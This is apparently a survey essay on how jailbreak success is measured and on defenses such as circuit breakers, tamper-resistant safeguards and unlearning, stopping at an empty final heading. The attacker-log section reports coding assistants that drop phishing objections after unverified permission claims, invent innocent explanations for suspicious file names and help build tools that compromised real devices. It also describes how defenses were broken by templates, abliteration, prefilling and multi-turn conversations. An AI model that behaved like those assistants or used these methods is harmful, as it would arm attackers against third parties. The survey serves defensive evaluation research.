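Researchers usually count a jailbreak as a success when a judge labels the answer harmful. Sceptics object that many of these answers would be useless to an attacker, and that simple attacks such as translation look dangerous partly because researchers graded the answers leniently. Tests of answer quality in 2024 and 2025 gave the sceptics good evidence, but their case is weaker for newer models.

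### Grading the answer as well as the refusal

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) retested the attack of translating requests into Scots Gaelic, for which Yong and colleagues had reported 43% success on GPT-4. Yong and colleagues had illustrated the attack with the first lines of an answer about explosives. Souly and colleagues sent the same request, read the whole answer, and found only vague remarks that nobody could act on. They describe the attack's output as generally empty or incoherent. But they published only three sampled answers to one request and no new success rate, so the retest casts doubt on the 43% figure without replacing it.

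StrongREJECT, their benchmark, combines 313 forbidden requests with a stricter grader. A language model reads each request and answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the grader calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A judge that only looks for refusals would count it as a full success. If an answer contains nothing specific that would help, the grader treats it as a refusal.

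To compare graders, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same scale and took the median rating for each. The table's first column of figures shows how far each grader's average was above the human average. The second shows how well the grader's ranking of 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Automatic grader | Average excess over human scores | Match with human ranking |
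| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge, which rates harmfulness | 0.208 | 0.16 |
| The judge from the PAIR attack | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench, a model trained to grade answers | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.85 |

Searching responses for refusal phrases, the method Robey and colleagues used to test SmoothLLM, overstated the average score by almost half the scale. If anything, it tended to rank less effective attacks above more effective ones, though 17 attacks are too few to establish that pattern.

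Souly and colleagues then ran 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only six averaged above 0.3 on GPT-4o. The most effective were PAIR and a group of persuasion attacks in which one language model writes arguments to persuade another, and both produce ordinary language. GCG suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models, so stricter grading did not favor the more technical attack.

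An attacker who chose the best of the 37 attacks for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the highest of many scores favors answers the grader overrated, and the grader was instructed to give the higher score when unsure. Even so, the fact that most attacks give poor answers offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying until one gives a good answer.

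Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a lower score under an attack had to reflect a worse answer. The attacks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores the most on 171 harmless exam questions.

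*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several graders and found that StrongREJECT did consistently well on two datasets, though the choice of grader could change the conclusions about an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses StrongREJECT's rubric. But the rubric has no separate check for accuracy, so an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. The designers also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score therefore shows that the model helped, but gives little indication of how much the attacker gained over an ordinary web search.

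### The jailbreak tax

Few researchers can check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and those who can may not want to publish the result. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. The researchers instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then attacked the models and graded their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, so the model's existing safety training made it refuse most of them.

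The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

T = (B − J) / B,

where B is the accuracy of the original model and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken one on the questions it answers. Leaving refusals out of J separates the quality of the answers from the attack's success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, its accuracy fell to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Translation into other languages, which the study tested with Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, cut the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%. PAIR and a related attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the rewritten problems, but the tax across the attacks was as high as 26%.

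Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, barely reduced the accuracy of the answers it obtained, but it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions when the model was instructed to refuse them. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

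PAIR did very badly in this test despite doing very well in the StrongREJECT test, and the kind of request probably explains much of the difference. When PAIR rewrites a mathematics problem, it can alter a detail that changes the answer. Rewriting a request for a misleading news article does much less harm. But altered questions may not be the whole explanation, because TAP, a related method, still had one of the highest jailbreak taxes after Nikolić and colleagues told its attacking model to preserve the core of each question.

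In repeat experiments on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the jailbreak tax stayed about as high for most attacks. If this pattern had continued, developers could reasonably have expected jailbreaks to keep damaging stronger models' answers.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported the opposite trend. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced outside testers who had attacked its safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode the request, and the others use methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimized text.

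The models answered five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Zhu and colleagues combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets, in percent. Relative loss is the same measure as the jailbreak tax, calculated for each set and then averaged.

| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbroken | Relative loss |
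| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.7 |

Most of the loss in the last row comes from the set on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it fell by an average of 2.9 points. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking outscored Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak on all five sets. An attacker could therefore get better answers by jailbreaking a strong model than by asking a weaker one that doesn't refuse.

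Better decoding explains much of the trend. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers. This may also reconcile the study with the Llama results, because PAIR can remove details from a question before the target model receives it, and a stronger target can't restore them. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different models and attacks.

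Elaborate attacks generally reduce a model's accuracy more than simple ones. The loss rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69, for both ciphers and other attacks. Base64, Morse code and swapping letters for similar-looking numbers reduced the strongest models' accuracy by almost nothing. A cipher that hides text in modified Fibonacci sequences reduced the protected models' accuracy by about a third.

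Some optimized attacks reduced model performance as little as the simple ones did. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any model. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a request past a guard classifier, reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%. Both attacks add text but leave the question readable. The loss therefore depends more on how much harder the attack makes the question to understand than on whether a person or an algorithm produced it. A claim of permission makes the question almost no harder to understand, so it should cause little loss, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test such claims alone. They also didn't test past-tense rewording, verse or translation into rare languages.

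Multiple-choice questions are easier for a model than the tasks involved in most real misuse. In the two-step versions, the model received the answer options in plain text after reasoning about the encoded question, whereas an attacker who needs complete instructions has no answer options to provide. The questions were also harmless, and all the models came from the company that ran the study.

Jailbreaks may still greatly reduce performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. For the cipher attacks, Zhu and colleagues had the agent try to keep working in cipher, because a monitor could block plain text. ROT13, which shifts letters through the alphabet, lowered the score by only 1.7%, but the other eight attacks each lowered it by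 at least 10%.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

An attack that produces good answers in a laboratory may go unused. Some of the most direct evidence of what attackers type comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save their users' prompts, and Talos had collected such records from attackers' machines.

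Attackers often just claimed to own the systems they were targeting, and the researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Other attackers described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split a project into small tasks across several sessions, and one wrote a general claim of authorization into the assistant's memory so it would apply to every later session.

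In one case, a model said a bulk email campaign was close to phishing because the recipients had apparently never signed up. When the operator claimed, without evidence, that they were his own former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. In another case, a model built an attack tool for someone who claimed to be testing his home network. It later objected repeatedly, but by then the tool's basic functions worked, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

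Attackers didn't always get what they asked for. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, and models frequently demanded proof of permission in several dubious bug bounty projects. An attacker who met refusals while probing apps on the messaging service Telegram switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A refusal can therefore slow an attacker without stopping the attack, although the replacement model may be less capable.

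The logs are also evidence that the answers were usable, because some of the resulting tools worked on real targets. One operator used AI to build software that steals passwords and access keys, and its output appeared to come from 54 targets. But the mail platform failed a basic authentication check throughout the recorded period, and another user's password tester made about 1.9 million guesses without logging in. According to Talos, novices produced tools that worked but had limited functions, while skilled attackers got far more out of the same kind of assistant. In these cases, the operator's skill seems to have limited the results more than any damage the jailbreak did to the model's answers.

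Splitting an attack into smaller tasks requires no gradients or encoding, but it is only partly naive because whoever designs the tasks needs a good understanding of how to run an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* (2026), Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit that Oasis Security analyzed, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written procedures. No single agent was given the overall goal. The instructions also used neutral words, and Talos found little or no sign of refusals.

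### How far the logs can be trusted

Talos had these logs because their owners were careless. An episode of its podcast, Beers with Talos, covers attackers who accidentally leak their own infrastructure. People who design optimized attacks may also take care to delete the evidence, so the sample probably overrepresents simple methods. Talos also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attackers use AI effectively. It doesn't state how many logs or attackers it studied, or how often models refused, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

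It is also hard to tell who counts as an attacker. A professional tester and a criminal may send the same request with the same claim of permission, and if the claim is true, complying isn't a safety failure. Talos judged that one bug bounty project appeared legitimate but couldn't determine the purpose of some others. The logs come mainly from coding assistants, so they provide little evidence about people seeking help with biological weapons or harassment.

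Companies that run AI models see a different sample of misuse, because they can investigate only what they notice but don't depend on attackers leaving files exposed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed a year of Anthropic's investigations and questioned the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication indicates how dangerous they are. Google Cloud describes another plain-language attack, in which a group looking for flaws in devices told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

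Earlier research on other AI systems suggests the same. Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed 100 phishing pages from real attackers and a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attackers who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence that attackers use gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions.

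The phishing pages and the prompt logs agree, which is more persuasive than either alone because their targets and methods of collection were so different. Both samples can still miss attacks that nobody notices. Attackers also have little reason to use an optimized attack while a false claim of permission works, so what they do now doesn't show what they would do against a better defense. Anyone can compute gradients on freely available models, and Zhu and colleagues found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which doesn't even need gradients, got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of requests.

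### Weighting attacks in a test

A tester can allow for the sceptics' objection by giving more weight to attacks that produce good answers. If an attack gets through at rate s and has a jailbreak tax of T, it retains roughly

s(1 − T)

of the model's original usefulness. By this measure, the Fibonacci cipher, which got past the classifier on 52% to 92% of requests and cost about a third of accuracy, retains between 35% and 61%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, with a loss below 5% on the protected models, retains at least 87%. These are rough estimates, because Zhu and colleagues measured the two quantities on different questions, and a request that the classifier let through could still have met a refusal from the model.

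The tax has to be measured on the model under test, because a tax measured on Llama 3.1 or Haiku 4.5 would make many attacks on Opus 4.6 look much less useful than they are. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

Evidence about real attackers is more useful for deciding which attacks a test must include than for deciding how much each should count in an average. False claims of permission and divided tasks clearly belong in any test of a coding assistant, because people already use them and they take almost no effort. But giving optimized attacks zero weight because they don't appear in the logs would be as much a mistake as neglecting simple ones. An attacker who finds the simple methods blocked can try the optimized ones, which is another reason to judge a defense by its worst result instead of its average.

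If a project is split into fragments that each look harmless, a test that grades one answer at a time will record no failure, even when the fragments add up to a working attack tool. Testers therefore have to grade the finished project. They also need to run the same kinds of projects for honest security professionals, because otherwise a defense could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone who claims permission, including the people who have it.

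## Defenses trained into the model, 2024 to 2026

Attackers get around ordinary refusal training by changing the request. From 2024, researchers tried to make the model itself harder to attack, either by attacking it throughout training or by disrupting its internal states when it begins a harmful answer. The best of these defenses cut the success rate of automated attacks to a few percent. But experienced human attackers who talked to the defended models for up to half an hour still got harmful answers more than half the time.

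### R2D2: training against suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests and automated attacks for comparing models, along with a defense called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 applies the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to text. While the model trains, GCG keeps searching for suffixes that work on it, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests that contain them.

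The main obstacle was computing time. One GCG search took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and training needed eight attacked prompts at each of 500 steps, or about 1,300 hours of searching. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each step they drew eight from the pool, improved the suffixes with five rounds of GCG, and trained the model on them. Every 50 steps they restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

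Let x be an attacked prompt, t the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, and r a fixed refusal. The model learns to minimize

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_chat.

The first term makes the agreeable opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. L_chat is the usual loss on harmless conversations and keeps the model useful.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Llama 2. R2D2 also made every other attack in the study less successful, but the reductions were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues warned that training against a few attacks might not protect a model from the rest.

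In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later found that R2D2 answered 16.5% of harmful requests with no attack, but only 7.8% when a GCG suffix was added. The model had probably learned to treat a gibberish suffix as a reason to refuse, which would also help explain why simply putting requests in the past tense worked so well on it.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) tested R2D2 on 50 AdvBench requests. The attack puts each request into a handwritten template and adds a 25-token suffix. For up to 10,000 rounds, a random search changes a few neighboring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The attack needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

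Their standard template succeeded on 8% of requests, and thousands of rounds of random search raised that only to 12%. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a differently structured template that gave the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate. The new template worked on 90% of requests without any search, and on 100% with it.

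This attack is computationally naive, since the template alone accounted for most of its success, but it took skill and was tailored to its target. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the template because they had noticed a weakness in R2D2, and it worked less well on other models such as Llama 2.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues wanted a defense that didn't depend on recognizing attacks. They argued that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. A defense that disrupts those states should therefore work against attacks nobody has seen.

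The training used two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For models that already refused well, the first collection left out the harmful requests, because they would have triggered a refusal before the model reached the states that the training was meant to change.

Write h₀ for the original model's internal representation of a text and h for the new model's. The training minimizes

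c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new model's representation of harmful text away from the representation that used to produce harmful answers. The second term keeps the new model's representation of ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. After training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to break off into gibberish.

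The table gives the original study's attack success rates in percent. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In an embedding attack, the attacker changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires full access to the model.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
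| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

These tests included several naive attacks, and circuit breakers did well against them. Prefilling, which takes almost no skill, worked on 85% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 but only 3% of requests to the protected one. The protected model's scores for general ability barely changed, although it refused 6.2% of real users' harmless prompts, up from 2.2%. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls, gave harmful answers only under the embedding attack.

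These results had two limits. When Zou and colleagues trained a model on only one category of harm, how well it resisted another depended largely on how similar the two were. They also focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer.

### Half an hour with a human tester

In summer 2024, Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, had people try longer conversations. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave the testers a plain chat window and 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. An answer counted as harmful only if a reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it harmful.

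The testers attacked four versions of Llama 3, defended with circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT and DERTA. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Success rates are in percent, and the combined column counts a request as a success if any of six automated attacks worked on it.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers | Average minutes per human success |
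| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

Automated attacks never worked on Cygnet and occasionally worked on the plain circuit breakers, a related defense, but people broke Cygnet more often than the plain circuit breakers. The figures for automated attacks on Cygnet come from its designers' own tests, which may have used different instructions to the model.

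The testers' comments suggest why. Several found that the model with circuit breakers produced gibberish when they used particular words, and that they could avoid this by using other words for the same things. If the disturbance depends on internal states that plainly harmful text produces, a conversation in which nothing looks harmful may never produce those states. The defense does respond to more than particular words, though. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* pointed out that it also rejected harmful requests in French and at least one that relied on a euphemism.

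Like naive attackers, the expert testers wrote in plain language and used no gradients, but most had already tested at least three leading models before release, and they adjusted their approach after each refusal. A beginner with the same 30 minutes would presumably do worse.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The human attacks could use more than one message, more than one tester and any of three randomness settings, while the automated attacks got a single message. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, which suggests the extra turns mattered, but Li and colleagues didn't try limiting the testers to one. The results show that automated scores greatly overstated the protection. They don't show how much protection remained, because Li and colleagues didn't report how often the same people could break Llama 3 without any added defense. One tester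 thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than the ordinary model.

### Retesting circuit breakers from the inside

Circuit breakers also did worse against better optimized attacks. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and raised its success rate from the reported 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%. The first test had used the right kind of attack, but in a version that didn't work properly, as had happened with many image defenses.

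Someone who can only type messages can't use an embedding attack, and Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agreed that their finding might not carry over to ordinary use. But the finding undercuts the claim that the defense removes a model's ability to produce harmful answers, because an attacker with full access could still get them.

A second retest changed the target of the search. According to *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the optimized attacks in the original study had all tried to make the model begin with a particular kind of agreeable opening. Aiming for a different opening made the model moderately vulnerable, and a search guided by the model's internal activity broke it easily. None of this is naive. Both the retests and the conversations departed from what the original tests had covered, but the retests needed the model's weights and the conversations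 needed only a chat window. (Hughes and colleagues' random changes to spelling and capitals, which also got past circuit breakers, needed even less skill.)

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and a few harmful examples can be enough to remove its refusals. Several defenses try to make this harder. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced one called TAR, which simulates the attack during training. At each step, it fine-tunes the current model on harmful data, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce that harm:

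min over θ of E[ L_harm(attack(θ)) ] + λ · L_ordinary(θ).

E averages over a set of simulated attacks, and the last term preserves ordinary performance. This resembles adversarial training for images, except that the attacker changes the model's weights instead of the image.

SEAM uses a different idea, which is to make harmful training ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small training step of size η against g_h changes the ordinary loss by about

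−η · (g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for other tasks point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each training step toward harmful answers raises the loss on other tasks, making the model worse at them.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) retested TAR and an earlier defense, RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), repeating the attack with other random seeds, or changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data, was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and an attacker can change it without any thought.

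An updated version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, confirmed the problem. It repeated an attack of 1,000 training steps with five data orders. The defense held for about 500 steps every time, and after that the result depended on the order. The paper also reported that a common software library had been replacing the seeds its users chose with a default one, so runs meant to differ may have used the same order. TAR's training used simulated attacks of only 64 steps, and resisting about 500 was still a large improvement on earlier defenses.

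RepNoise varied even more. *Representation Noising* (2024) reported that with one seed the defense withstood three passes through the harmful data, while with another it failed after one pass at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) compared RepNoise with a new defense, BECON, over three seeds. After the same attack, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and BECON had 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. On the first seed alone, RepNoise would look clearly better. But an attacker can run all three seeds and keep the most harmful model, so the relevant figure for RepNoise is 44.4 rather than the average of 32.3.

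An attacker can also succeed by training for longer. *A Few Steps Further* started with defenses that were working as intended and continued the same attack for three full passes through the data, without making it more sophisticated, and the protection eroded. The attacker decides how long to train, so testing a defense up to a fixed number of steps doesn't show that it will hold beyond them.

These attacks are only partly naive, because fine-tuning uses gradients. But the changes that defeated the safeguards took no more skill than the original attack.

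### Getting past the safeguards without training

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because the harmful knowledge usually comes from pretraining and malicious fine-tuning mostly removes the refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simpler ways of removing them in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. One was prefilling, which begins the model's reply to every request with the same harmless-looking opening. The other was abliteration, which compares the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, estimates the direction associated with refusing, and erases it from the weights.

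The table shows success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B before and after abliteration. BeaverTails and the other two datasets are sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR held up better, but its apparent success on HarmBench is doubtful. The TAR model already answered 29% of HarmBench requests without an attack, and another table in the same paper lists 77% instead of 33% under attack for what seems to be the same experiment.

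Kuo and colleagues describe a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across all models and sizes. The abstract of the 2026 conference paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the top of the range as 97%.

Those rates come from trying 96 versions of the attack on each request and counting a success if any version worked. With SEAM, a version chosen at random worked on only 4% of BeaverTails requests. But an attacker can first test the versions on other requests to find the most effective ones. The best version found this way worked on 58%, and at least one of the best ten worked on 70%.

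Prefilling is the more naive of the two attacks, and on this model it added at most nine percentage points to a safeguarded model's attack success rate. It worked better on smaller models. For SEAM on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, prefilling raised the success rate from 3% to 20%, abliteration raised it to 41%, and both together raised it to 80%. Abliteration requires no gradients, training or knowledge of the safeguard, but it requires access to the weights and some technical skill.

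SEAM and TAR could be defended on the grounds that their designers promised only resistance to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of both defenses, and simulated only 4 to 16 attack steps for TAR where its designers had used 64, so the originals might do better. But anyone who can fine-tune a downloaded model can also edit it, and would probably try editing first because it is easier, so a safeguard that stops only fine-tuning gives the model's publisher little reason to feel safe.

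Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training of the safeguards, which lowered the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reported in August that research on tampering still focused mainly on fine-tuning. It identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 models in an attempt to make such results comparable.

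### Unlearning

If a model's knowledge is itself the problem, a developer can try to remove it through unlearning, which means training the model to forget. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes an early attempt, which was meant to make Llama 2 forget J.K. Rowling's books. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, the retrained model answered "a talking cat and a dragon".

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a later method for dangerous knowledge, is a forerunner of circuit breakers. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it pushes the model's representation of the unwanted material toward c·u, a random vector u of length 1 multiplied by a constant c, and holds everything else in place:

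minimize ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_keep) − h₀(x_keep)‖².

This makes the model unable to use the knowledge when someone asks about it in the expected form. The knowledge may still be in the model, and a tester can start to check by asking in another way.

Lynch and colleagues did this for the Harry Potter model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They translated the prompts, pressed the model to remember, or gave it a short summary of the story first. Because a model could look knowledgeable just by repeating the summary, their grader gave full marks only for details that were unique to the books and absent from the prompt.

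In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and another unlearning method, partly by rewording and translating questions. They concluded that unlearning teaches a model to filter certain questions, and that simple prompting can get past the filter. Their best evidence was that 100 steps of further training on ordinary web text fully restored the model's score on biology questions in most cases. That text is unlikely to have taught the model so much specialized biology so quickly, so most of the knowledge was probably still there after unlearning.

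But rewording doesn't always work. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), a version of Llama 3 8B with RMU scored 27.7% on multiple-choice biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Turning the questions into poems or conversations, translating them into Farsi, German or Korean, and adding irrelevant text left the score between 25% and 28%.

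Scale AI's testers also tried to get full answers to 43 biology questions from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with RMU, an unlearning method. They recovered 51.2% of the answers, while six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%. This study and the previous one may have used different RMU settings, and 43 questions is a small sample. The testers had no technical training in the subject and spent 240 hours recovering 22 answers, or about 11 hours each. Unlearning seems to have hidden the knowledge well enough to defeat a quick rewording, but patient people could still recover much of it.

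### Conversations with current commercial models

The defenses above protect small open models. The most extensive recent comparison of commercial models comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks, which used methods such as role-play, gradual escalation, or splitting a request into pieces.

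Single prompts succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks 7.9% to 88.3%. The table gives percentages for six of the models, with some figures from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
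| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |

The models rank quite differently on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Single-prompt attacks worked almost equally often on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite and Grok also had similar single-prompt rates, yet Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

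Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate may be misleading. An attacker who can send many messages can also send just one, so allowing more messages can't make the attacker weaker. Yet all three Amazon models in the study did better in the multi-turn test. As with hardness inversion in image defenses, the likely explanation is that the multi-turn attacks weren't the best available, or that the two tests used different kinds of requests. Hate speech, profanity and specialized advice accounted for many of the single-turn failures. The higher of each model's two figures is therefore the better guide for a buyer. By that measure Nova 2 Lite, at 34.1%, does worse than both Claude models and GPT-5.4.

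Cisco tested the models through their programming interfaces, without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add, so the rates don't describe any particular chatbot. A single setting can also change them. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast and kept everything else the same, its multi-turn rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could roughly double that rate without changing models.

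## Guard classifiers that recognize familiar prompts, 2024 to 2026

A model's safety training leaves gaps, so many companies add a guard classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and a company can replace it without retraining the model. Several popular guards do very well on published collections of attacks but much worse on harmful prompts that look different from those attacks, including some that state the request plainly.

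### Training a guard

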